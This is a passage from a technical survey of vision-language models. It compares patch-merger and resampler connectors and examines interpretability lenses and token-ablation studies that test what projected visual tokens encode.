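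At 4× compression, the resampler had four times as many tokens as at 16×, yet it scored slightly lower with 4 million training examples and almost 3 points lower with 8 million. Doubling the training data also made the 4× resampler worse, and its OCRBench score fell by 5 points. The merger improved with more tokens and with more data, as one would expect.

As with the Q-Former in Lin and colleagues' test, extra queries can't reduce the information the resampler can pass on, so the merger's 6.7-point lead must be partly due to the resampler being poorly trained. Using the same recipe for both connectors is fair in one sense, but the recipe may suit the merger better. A resampler with its own learning rate or a longer first stage might do better at 4×. The test does show that, under this recipe, the merger gives a better model than the resampler, and a much better one when tokens are plentiful.

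### Does built-in layout explain the difference?

Fang and colleagues attribute the merger's lead to spatial structure. Each of its tokens comes from a fixed block of patches, so the image's layout is built in, while the resampler has to learn to represent it. They argue that parameter count isn't the cause, because the resampler had more parameters than the merger at the lower compression, where it lost by the largest margins.

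The OCRBench scores fit this explanation, since reading depends on the order and position of small shapes. The effect of training data fits less well. If the resampler only needed more examples to learn the layout, its deficit should shrink as the data grows. But at 4× compression the deficit doubled, and at 16× it rose and then fell.

Other experiments test the idea more directly by keeping attention but limiting the area each query covers. Cha and colleagues built a second connector, the D-Abstractor, which uses learned queries like a resampler. Each query starts from its own point on an even grid over the image and samples features around that point. In the finished 7-billion-parameter models, the D-Abstractor scored 70.8 on MMBench and the convolutional C-Abstractor scored 70.1. The C-Abstractor was slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks. Learned queries can evidently perform well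 when each is tied to a location in the image.

Fang and colleagues also tried attention within 2 by 2 blocks of patches, but in the image encoder rather than the connector. Using the top left patch as the query gave an average score of 70.5, compared with 69.8 for joining the four patches and applying an MLP. Attention itself therefore doesn't seem to be why resamplers perform worse.

The source of the queries can also affect accuracy. *TokenPacker*'s connector uses points in a reduced copy of the image features as its queries. When Li and colleagues replaced them with learned queries, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on general questions (VQAv2), 1.8 on GQA and 1.3 on TextVQA. The result was slightly worse than passing on the reduced features without attention. The connector probably has less to learn when each query already contains information about its region than when the queries are the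 same for every image.

Together, these experiments support Fang and colleagues' explanation. Another factor is that a resampler's queries start without any image content. The experiments don't rule out a resampler learning the layout, and Qwen-VL's resampler keeps positions well enough for the model to locate objects accurately.

### Where a resampler does best

Resamplers come closest to mergers when the token budget is tight. At 16× compression, a merger has to fit 16 patches into each token, whether they show clear sky or small print. A resampler can in principle use many of its queries for the print and few for the sky. The small leads in Fang and colleagues' 16× results and the resampler's slight advantage with 64 tokens in *TokenPacker* are consistent with this. Neither experiment tested whether the queries divided up the image this way.

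More training data may also narrow the merger's lead over the resampler. The smallest lead in Fang and colleagues' test, 0.4 points, came at 16 million examples, the most they used to train the resampler. The *MM1* models, for which the type of connector hardly mattered, were trained on far more. Fang and colleagues continued training with the merger to 64 million examples, and the average rose from 72.5 to 76.2. It is unknown whether a resampler would have caught up by then.

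A fixed token budget is especially attractive for video, because a merger's output grows with every frame, while Flamingo's resampler produces 64 tokens for a whole clip. This saves computation but doesn't guarantee that the tokens keep the important information. In the test by Han and colleagues described earlier, a Q-Former couldn't tell whether clips were playing forwards or backwards, although an MLP with the same number of tokens could. Molmo2 saves video tokens without global queries, by pooling larger blocks of patches.

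### What current models use

Most of the recent open models in this report keep each token tied to a block of patches. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 use 2 by 2 patch mergers. Molmo2, from 2026, pools by attention within small windows. *LLaVA-UHD v4* has a merging step inside the encoder and ends with a patch merger. Its tokens still come from known blocks, but the encoder's later layers mix information between blocks within each slice.

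Resamplers are still used. Laurençon and colleagues describe one in MiniCPM-V 2.6, a 2024 model from a series designed to run on phones, where using few tokens is especially helpful. Like the one in Idefics2, it has 64 learned queries, but it adds two-dimensional position encodings, which address the weakness found in the spatial tests. Several MiniCPM-V researchers also worked on *LLaVA-UHD v4*, which found the merger better, so that group had built resamplers itself.

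There is little evidence from the leading closed models. McKinzie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that almost nothing was known about the architecture of such models, and their developers still rarely disclose which connector they use.

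## Can tokens from an MLP projector be read as words?

Visual tokens and word vectors have the same width, so researchers can find the words whose vectors are most like a given visual token. They call such methods lenses.

A lens can support three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The token has a readable neighbour, meaning that a word vector close to it fits the image.
- The language model uses that content when it produces an answer.
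- The reading is complete, so the word captures everything the token contains about the image.

Most of the published evidence is about readable neighbours.

### Three lenses

A lens compares a visual token's state at some layer of the language model with a list of reference vectors, each with a description, and returns the descriptions of the most similar vectors. Krojer and colleagues point out that lenses differ only in their reference vectors and their measure of similarity.

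The embedding lens takes its reference vectors from the input embedding matrix, where entry v of the vocabulary has the row e_v. It scores each entry by cosine similarity:

score(v) = (h · e_v) / (‖h‖ ‖e_v‖)

The logit lens takes them from the output matrix, where the same entry has the vector u_v, and scores by dot product:

score(v) = u_v · h

A dot product favours long reference vectors, while cosine similarity ignores length. If h is (1, 1), the reference vector (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 1 and a dot product of 2. The reference vector (4, 0) has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 and a dot product of 4. The two measures would therefore pick different words.

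LatentLens compares h with states from inside the language model. The method first runs the model on a large collection of sentences and stores the state r(j, t, m) of word t in sentence j at layer m. It then computes:

score(j, t, m) = cos(h, r(j, t, m))

LatentLens returns a sentence with the matching word marked. Layer m can differ from the layer h comes from. The other two lenses use the same vector for "clocks" in every context, while LatentLens gives "clocks" at the end of "stone tower with gold clocks" a vector specific to that phrase. The vector is specific because attention has added information from the earlier words.

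Krojer and colleagues used about three million short descriptions of image regions from the Visual Genome dataset. They stored up to 20 states per vocabulary entry at each of eight layers, which takes about 26 gigabytes per language model.

### Three readings of the same patch

In one example, LatentLens matched a patch from a church tower to phrases such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer shown, while the logit lens gave a few relevant words only at a late layer.

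They also applied all three lenses to randomly chosen patches. The table has three of these, with the top phrase from LatentLens and the top three entries from the others:

| Language model, encoder and layer | LatentLens | Embedding lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, CLIP, layer 16 | man with balding head standing near cart | him, men, Boys | minority, mostly, oya |
| Llama 3, CLIP, layer 24 | lime green, apricot orange | Gold, gold, white | GOLD and two code fragments |
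| Qwen2, SigLIP, layer 16 | framed pencil sketch on wall | There, div, -cut | fdc and two unreadable entries |

For the first patch, LatentLens and the embedding lens return text referring to men. For the second, all three methods return colours. For the third, only LatentLens gives a recognisable description.

### Why the logit lens can return the next word

The logit lens has a further problem with images of written text. At a visual token where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato".

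The cause is the output matrix, which is trained to predict the next word from the state after the last layer. In a text that contains "couch potato", the final state at "couch" should have a higher dot product with the vector for "potato" than with the vector for "couch". Visual tokens pass through the same layers, so one that encodes "couch" can also move towards the vector for "potato", even though the training loss includes no prediction at that position.

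A logit-lens reading in the last layers may be a prediction of the next token. In the first layers, the readings are often meaningless because the hidden states are still far from a form the output matrix can decode.

### Early readings, 2021 to 2023

*ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021) used the embedding lens before LLaVA existed. It turned a single CLIP vector for a whole image into ten vectors for the language model GPT-2, then looked up the nearest vocabulary entry to each. When an MLP produced the vectors and GPT-2 was fine-tuned, the entries included relevant words such as "motorcycle". When a small transformer produced the vectors and GPT-2 was frozen, the entries were "essentially unreadable", and many of the vectors were the same from image to image.

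Mokady and colleagues suggest that when GPT-2 is frozen, the vectors also have to steer it towards writing captions. The version with unreadable vectors wrote slightly better captions on COCO (a CIDEr score of 113.1, against 108.4), so good captions didn't require readable vectors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing GPT-2, because the network that produced the vectors also changed. None of the ten vectors corresponds to an image patch.

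In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion parameters, by training a single linear layer on captions. With a CLIP encoder, the combined model captioned images and answered visual questions about as well as a similar model that also trained the encoder and extra layers inside GPT-J. Even BEIT, an encoder trained only on images, conveyed properties such as an animal's size, though it was worse at conveying exact categories, such as whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant.

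Merullo and colleagues conclude that image models and language models organise concepts in similar ways. Their result doesn't require a visual token to be close to any word, since GPT-J only has to respond to it appropriately.

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, tested whether the tokens were close to words, using the BEIT version of that model. For 1,000 photographs, they found the five vocabulary entries nearest to each visual token. They then used CLIPScore, which compares text and images with CLIP, to measure how well those entries matched the photograph. The visual tokens scored 19.17, random vectors 19.22, and nouns from human captions 27.89.

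They then looked for where GPT-J translates the image into words, and found individual neurons that responded to particular image content. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses, and its output raised the scores of words such as "horses" and "ponies". For each image, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the first noun of the caption. Switching off the top 6,400, about 1.4% of GPT-J's feed-forward neurons, cut that noun's probability by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers made little difference.

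Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation happens inside the language model and that the projector's output doesn't readily encode interpretable meaning. The neuron experiment is good evidence that GPT-J does much of the translation. But the nearest-word test compares the output only with vocabulary entries, so it couldn't detect a resemblance to words in context.

### Testing the lenses on fifteen models

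Krojer and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger scale. They paired each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). For each of the nine pairs, they trained a three-layer MLP projector on detailed captions and kept everything else frozen, so the language models couldn't adapt to the visual tokens. They also tested six released models whose language models had also been trained on images.

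At each layer they studied, they took 100 random patches. The box that GPT-5 judged covered the token's position and its eight neighbours, and GPT-5 received the top five words from one lens at a time. For LatentLens, these were just the matching words, without their sentences. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words was related to the image in one of three ways:

- concretely, by naming something visible in the box
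- abstractly, by naming an associated idea or activity
- globally, by naming something elsewhere in the picture

To check GPT-5, they labelled 1,020 readings themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the majority label 84.4% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.68, which implies that p_e was about 0.51. GPT-5's agreement was therefore about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

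On average across all 15 models and all layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

The 68% should be compared with a baseline, because the test is easy to pass if even one of a token's five words has to be only loosely related. Two other experiments provide baselines. After 100 steps of training, when the projector had learned very little, about 12% of tokens already passed with LatentLens. With a projector trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, 38% passed, on generic words such as "upper" and "background".

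Some of LatentLens's lead over the other lenses probably also comes from the words it can return. All of them come from descriptions of pictures, while the other lenses choose from a vocabulary that includes word fragments, computer code and many languages. The 12% figure suggests that picture-related words alone can't explain most of the lead.

### Differences between layers and models

With the embedding lens, the share of interpretable tokens depends mainly on the language model. In the OLMo pairs, it was between 34% and 62% from the input onwards. It was 20% to 50% with Llama 3 and below 20% with Qwen2. The failure that Schwettmann and colleagues found in GPT-J is therefore not a general property of projected tokens.

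With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable in the early layers of every pair. The share rose to between 60% and 80% in the late layers of the OLMo pairs, but stayed low at every layer in three of the other pairs. With LatentLens, 60% to 85% of tokens were interpretable at almost every layer of every pair, though the share dropped to about 53% at the last layer of some OLMo pairs.

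A refinement called the tuned lens didn't help. It trains a small linear correction for each layer before applying the output matrix, so that early states give the same predictions as the final one. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens for each of four pairs. These are the average percentages of interpretable tokens:

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
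|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3, DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2, SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo, CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

We would expect this if the final prediction is the wrong target. A correction that better matches the model's next-word prediction doesn't bring the reading closer to what the token encodes.

Released models varied more than the nine controlled pairs. LatentLens found 86% of tokens interpretable in the 7-billion-parameter Molmo and 78% in the 72-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B were between 55% and 62%. LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached only 33% to 35%, and the reason is unknown. These models use plain MLP projectors, patch mergers or Molmo's pooling within small windows, so interpretable tokens occur with all three. None of the models uses a query resampler.

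### A linear projector works as well

Krojer and colleagues retrained the OLMo and CLIP pair with one change at a time. In the original, 72.3% of tokens were interpretable. The last column gives the average number of top five words that stayed the same:

| Change | Interpretable tokens | Top-five words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Single linear layer as projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
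| Captions of one sentence | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| "Top or bottom" task, language model frozen | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| "Top or bottom" task, language model trained too | 42.1% | 0.0 |

Differences of a few points could be sampling noise, because each layer's figure comes from only 100 patches and has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The linear projector clearly does no worse than the MLP.

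A linear projector also makes the readings easier to interpret. Its token is h = Wz, where z is the patch embedding, so for any reference vector r:

r · h = r · (Wz) = (Wᵀr) · z

The dot product between a token and a word is therefore the dot product between the original patch embedding and a fixed direction, Wᵀr. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of h and r, but the length of h is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect how the words rank. So at the input to the language model, LatentLens applies a large set of linear probes to the patch embedding, one for each stored word. The projector learned these directions from whole captions, with no labels for individual patches.

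The "top or bottom" results show that connecting an encoder to a language model is not enough to make the tokens readable. Readable tokens seem to require a task in which the model must describe the image's contents. DINOv2 was trained without captions, but its tokens were about as readable as CLIP's once the projector had been trained on captions.

### Input tokens resemble text from the middle layers

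LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any of the stored layers. In the OLMo and SigLIP pair, most of the nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input came from layer 8, although we might expect these tokens to be most like text in the first layers. In the Qwen2 and SigLIP pair, the most similar text came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and place it mostly between layers 8 and 16. All six released models had a similar pattern, although in Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4.

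A likely reason is that patch embeddings already contain context from the rest of the picture. A word entering the language model has no context and gains it over several layers of attention, so a visual token is more like a word that has been through those layers. This would also explain why the input embedding matrix is often a poor reference for interpreting visual tokens.

The exact layers are uncertain because the stored text comes only from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. A true peak at layer 11 would appear as a match with layer 8 or 16.

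Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens change little as they pass through a frozen language model. Their cosine similarity to their own input state often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for words it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. Vector length may partly explain this, since visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as word vectors. Each layer normalises a state before processing it, so a longer vector doesn't lead to a larger update. Adding a perpendicular update of length 10 to a vector of length 10 gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original, but adding the same update to a vector of length 100 gives 0.995. A visual token can therefore receive as much new information as a word does and still appear almost unchanged.

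### Punctuation in the late layers

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, applied the logit lens to image patches at layers 26 to 28. For most of the 11 patches they present, the top-ranked token was a punctuation mark or a word such as "a", "in" or "by".

They then removed part of each visual token. From the vectors of words in captions, they computed the average m and the principal components k₁, k₂ and so on, which are the directions in which the word vectors vary most. They subtracted the token's component along the first few of these directions:

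v′ = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

After this, the same patches gave words such as "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator". Saini and colleagues conclude that training makes visual tokens too similar to text, so statistical patterns in language obscure the visual evidence.

A simpler explanation for the punctuation is that articles and punctuation are likely next words almost anywhere in English, so a state that has moved towards predicting the next word may give them high scores whatever else it contains. The content words could still be present at lower ranks, and removing a few directions shared by the common words would bring them to the top. This also fits the better late-layer results in the OLMo pairs, where a token passed if any of its top five words was relevant. Saini and colleagues list only the top word, for a small number of patches.

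Their second piece of evidence is that a linear classifier that detects 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens did better at every layer after the removal. But deleting directions can't add information, and the classifier could already have given those directions zero weight. The removal must therefore have made the information easier for the classifier to learn from, which is a weaker result than showing that language had overwritten it.

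The removal changed the models' captions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 77.9% to 75.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions with such errors fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, and the share of real objects mentioned did not fall. The language model's output therefore depends on parts of a visual token that no content word describes.

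### Does the language model use what a lens finds?

Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether LatentLens's readings correspond to anything that affects the model's output. They tried setting either interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to zero, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

Readable neighbours don't guarantee that a model describes images well. The DINOv2 tokens were about as interpretable as the CLIP and SigLIP tokens, but the DINOv2 pairs scored between 4.3 and 4.5 for caption quality on a scale of 1 to 10, while the CLIP and SigLIP pairs scored between 6.6 and 7.1.

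An experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B from July 2026 compared readings with answers directly. It used the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that estimates how a state affects the words a model will produce later. Before applying the output matrix, it multiplies the state by a matrix J, which describes the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final states:

score(v) = u_v · (J h)

The model was asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs without one, and it answered yes every time. At the image positions, however, words for objects that were in the picture had a median rank of 16 among the 32,000 vocabulary entries, while "lamp" had a median rank of 111. Words for absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked around 430. The ordinary logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones.

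The question came before the image in this test, so the visual tokens could attend to it, which is probably why mentioning a lamp raised the rank of "lamp". When the model had to choose between a lamp and the object actually shown, it gave the right word in 75 of 78 trials, so it could use the information from the image when the question required a comparison. Its yes-or-no errors are weak evidence about its vision, because it also answered yes for all 39 photographs that did contain a lamp.

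The same experiment edited the model's states to test whether the model uses the content read from them. Swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" made the model describe a Dalmatian on grass as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. This is better evidence that the model uses the content than any reading is, because changing the content changed the answer. But an exact swap produced only a tie between the two animals, and a full switch needed 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength. The edit also changed the prompt's states, so the effect can't be attributed to the visual tokens alone.

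### Errors despite readable evidence

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how often a model gets a question wrong even though its visual tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about the colour, material or shape of objects marked in a dataset of 6,074 photographs.

Their method, VELens, uses the logit lens to compare words and doesn't need the right word to come first. Suppose the right answer is "yellow":

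1. At each visual token inside the object's region, VELens finds the rank of "yellow" and calculates the share of words for other colours that rank below it.
2. It averages these shares over the region, which gives one score per layer.
3. A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers and decides whether there is evidence for "yellow".

If "yellow" ranks 400th and every other colour ranks lower, the evidence score is at its maximum, even though "yellow" would not appear in a list of the top five words. This helps explain why the logit lens can be poor at naming a token's content but still useful for testing a particular word.

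In LLaVA-1.6, VELens had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape. This area is the probability that an attribute the object has scores higher than one it doesn't have. In Qwen2.5-VL, the areas were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.87. A separate probe based on attention was better at detecting the object itself, so Veikherman and colleagues also report results with the two combined (0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen).

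They then looked only at wrong answers. They estimate that the necessary evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can report evidence that isn't there, they also calculated a lower bound:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds no evidence) / (the same share after adding noise to the object)

Noise is meant to hide the evidence, so the second share indicates how often the probe correctly finds nothing. The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. This assumption could fail if the probe relies on associations. For example, tokens that encode a banana may favour "yellow" even if they contain nothing about this banana's colour, and noise that hides the banana would remove that cue too.

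The probe also has an easier task than the language model. It receives the object's location and the right answer and only has to check whether they match, while the language model has to find the object and choose among up to 15 options.

To test whether the model could make better use of the evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's visual tokens. They added 2 to these attention scores before the softmax, which multiplies the tokens' weights by about 7.4 relative to all others. This corrected 25.2% of errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of errors where it hadn't. It also made about 5% of the correct answers wrong.

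The difference suggests that the model can use the evidence the probe detected. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object can't be the only cause. Some errors without detected evidence also disappeared, so either the probe missed some of what the tokens contained or the change in attention helped in another way. The test covers only simple attributes of single objects, not counting or relations between objects.

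### How much does a reading leave out?

Even an accurate word describes only part of a visual token. At layer 16, in two of the nine pairs that Krojer and colleagues trained, the cosine similarities between visual tokens and their nearest text neighbours formed two clusters, around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. The square of the cosine similarity between two vectors is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so at a similarity of 0.4, only 16% of the token's squared length lies along its nearest neighbour. Some of the remaining 84% may be the same for every image, but much of it could encode content that the neighbour doesn't describe.

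Rewording the matching phrases raises their similarity to the tokens only a little. Krojer and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the phrases for 20 tokens over several rounds, keeping the versions with the highest similarity, and the average gain was 0.017.

Nouns made up 45% to 50% of the lists of neighbours, colour words 3% to 6%, and words for shape or texture less than 1%. The tokens may still encode attributes that rarely appear in the lists, since Veikherman and colleagues could detect shapes quite reliably from visual tokens in a different model. Nouns could also be common because the descriptions in Visual Genome mostly name objects.

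Changing only the random seed replaced half of the top five words on average, although the new words were usually similar in meaning, so no particular list is the definitive content of a token. The surrounding phrase requires even more care because it describes a different photograph. In a sample of 50 good readings, Krojer and colleagues judged that the earlier words in the phrase improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

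A token with no readable neighbour may encode something the stored phrases don't cover, such as a detail of a medical scan, or a property with no single matching word, such as position. It may also contain very little about the image, and a lens alone can't distinguish between these cases.

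## Does each projected token describe its own patch?

With an MLP projector, each visual token comes from a known patch. Researchers often use this to draw heat maps. They score each token, for instance by how well it matches the word "cat", and colour its patch by the score. The map shows where the cat is only if each token mostly describes its own patch. This may not be true, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches before the projector.

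### Removing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues tested which visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B carry information about an object. Before the tokens entered the language model, they replaced selected ones with an average visual token computed from 50,000 other images. They used simple photographs with one object of interest that covered about 2 to 4% of the image. To rule out guesses from context, they kept only photographs in which the model recognised the object normally but failed when noise covered it.

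The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The high-gradient tokens are those that integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, rated as most important for the answer.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describe the image | "Is there a …?" | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
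| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| High-gradient | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 250 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Replacing 33 tokens in and around the object did far more damage than replacing 250 random ones, so information about an object is concentrated near its location in the image. But it also extends beyond the object's outline. When only the object's tokens were replaced, two thirds of the descriptions still mentioned it, and also replacing one ring of neighbouring tokens more than doubled the damage.

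The LLaVA-1.5 percentages in the first two tests are all multiples of 1/39 (1/41 for random tokens), so they seem to come from about 40 photographs, although the full dataset has 4,318. The results for LLaVA-Phi, a version with a different language model, seem to come from several hundred photographs and show the same pattern. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours removed the object from 82.9% of LLaVA-Phi's descriptions, compared with 61.5% for replacing 40 high-gradient tokens and 8.5% for replacing 40 random ones.

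Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models, including one with a patch merger. Removing an object's tokens reduced the models' ability to recognise it, and reduced their ability to locate it even more. They conclude that the essential information is within the object's boundaries, but as in the original experiment, also removing a margin of tokens around the object increased the effect.

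An object's tokens may identify it without containing its position relative to other objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) exchanged visual tokens between images in several Qwen-VL models and Pixtral. The tokens covering the objects contained too little information about the objects' order, and changing the answer from the first layer on required exchanging wider strips of the image.

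### Words at the object's position

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens, using 170 photographs with larger objects, about half as wide and a third as high as the image. In the best layer for each photograph, the top word was the object's name at an average of 23.7% of the object's positions. The best layer was usually late, averaging 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top word was the object's name at only 6.5% of the positions, and the best layer averaged 25.1 out of 29.

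Choosing the best layer for each photograph raises these figures, and requiring the object's exact name lowers them. Some readings were more specific than the name, such as "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross" for a patterned sweater. The improvement in later layers is partly due to the lens, since LatentLens found readable content at almost every layer.

Qwen2-VL has a patch merger rather than a cross-attention connector, so its few matches in early layers can't come from cross-attention in the connector, which Neo and colleagues suggest as a possible cause.

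In a photograph of apples, the lens returned number words at background positions, possibly a count of the apples. Overwriting those tokens did not change the model's description, and the lens still returned the number words afterwards. The number words must therefore have come from the language model's processing of other tokens. A heat map for such a number would highlight background patches that contain no apples.

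### Tokens that hardly change from image to image

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that many of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are almost the same in every photograph. They grouped tokens by cosine similarity just after the projector, using 10,000 COCO photographs, and distinguished three kinds:

- **Sink tokens** are nearly identical across images. Some come from patches with a very large norm in the encoder. Others later attract a large share of attention in the language model, where they have extreme values in the same two dimensions as the marker that starts the text.
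- **Dead tokens** form the largest cluster, about 30% of all visual tokens. Their similarity across images is above 0.98, they receive little attention, and the embedding lens matches them with punctuation and word fragments.
- **Alive tokens** are the remaining 60% or so. They are closer to the word embeddings and vary with the image.

Fan and colleagues then removed tokens from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 before they reached the language model:

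| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Sink and dead tokens together make up about 40% of the total, although these tests removed them separately. Removing the dead tokens even made the model better at locating objects, which suggests they had interfered with that task. A dead token still comes from a known patch, but its content hardly distinguishes that patch from thousands of others.

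Removing a token without loss doesn't prove that it was empty, because other tokens may contain the same information. Even removing about 170 alive tokens lowered the score on general questions by only 1.5 points. The results on locating objects are stronger evidence that dead tokens are empty, because removing them helped while removing alive tokens hurt.

These clusters appear in both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. Fan and colleagues found no such repetition in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. In LLaVA-1.5, dead tokens become distinct around layer 21 of the CLIP encoder, before the projector receives them. The 40% figure therefore describes LLaVA-1.5 with its frozen CLIP encoder, not MLP projectors in general.

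### How much can one patch hold?

To see how many attributes a single token can contain, Fan and colleagues made 70 images in which an object or a few characters fit exactly into one patch. They asked the model what was shown, what colour it was and how many there were. The model recognised only six of the 30 objects, but for five of those it also got the colour and number right. It could read short strings such as "Ty" and "Jack", but not "gb", which the language model's vocabulary splits into two pieces.

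Fan and colleagues conclude that one token can combine several attributes. Six objects are little evidence for this, and fitting an object into one patch doesn't confine its information to one token. The encoder can copy some of it into the tokens of the surrounding blank patches, which the model also received. A stricter test would give the model only the token from the object's patch.

Answers to the colour questions can depend strongly on a patch's surroundings. In one image, the model's answer for the colour of a digit 9 was green. The answer stayed green when the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but changed when they recoloured the background. A patch's position on the map is therefore a poor guide to which pixels determined an answer about it.

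### Skipping the language model's visual processing

Visual tokens can also exchange information inside the language model. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which attention or the feed-forward network no longer updated the visual tokens, although the text could still attend to them.

| Version | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
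| Standard | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| No attention updates | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| No feed-forward updates | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 |

The paper's appendix swaps the results of the two reduced versions, but the figures here match the explanation in its main text. Either way, answering general questions takes little further processing of the visual tokens, while locating objects depends on it. This fits Schaumlöffel and colleagues' finding that the language model reconstructs positions from token order.

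In another set of trained versions, the visual tokens skipped the first layers and entered the language model at a later one. The average score was 53.3 when they entered at layer 5, 52.9 at layer 6 and 51.3 at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the standard model. The best entry point is only about a sixth of the way through the 32 layers, although Fan and colleagues describe this as injection into the middle layers. Because these models were retrained, they show which processing a model can do without, but the original LLaVA-1.5 may still use that processing.

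### Do high-norm tokens summarise the image?

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder uses its few high-norm patches to store information about the whole image. If so, the visual tokens projected from those patches would describe the whole image rather than their own patch. Fan and colleagues instead find that these tokens are almost identical across images and argue that they carry no image-specific meaning.

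In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) support the earlier view. They averaged each photograph's high-norm embeddings from CLIP and trained a linear classifier on the result to predict which of ten kinds of object the photograph showed. It was 86.5% accurate, compared with 51.2% for an average of five ordinary embeddings. Accuracy in predicting which quarter of the image contained the object was only 31.0% and 29.5% respectively, with chance at 25%. The high-norm embeddings contained much more information than ordinary ones about what was in the image, but very little about where it was.

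Fan and colleagues measured a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the high-norm tokens of different images. This sounds incompatible with the classifier's success, but both results can be true. Suppose each vector has a constant part of length c, the same for every image, and a perpendicular part of length r that is unrelated from one image to the next. The cosine similarity between two images is then

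c² / (c² + r²)

With c = 100 and r = 10, this is 10,000 / 10,100, or about 0.99. The vectors look almost identical, but a linear classifier can ignore the constant part and use the rest.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fewer than four activation values in the large version of CLIP were far larger than all others and stayed nearly the same across images. Setting the two largest to zero greatly reduced the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, while fixing them at their average had almost no effect, so they act as constants that the encoder needs. Subtracting the average vector before comparing images would show how much the rest varies.

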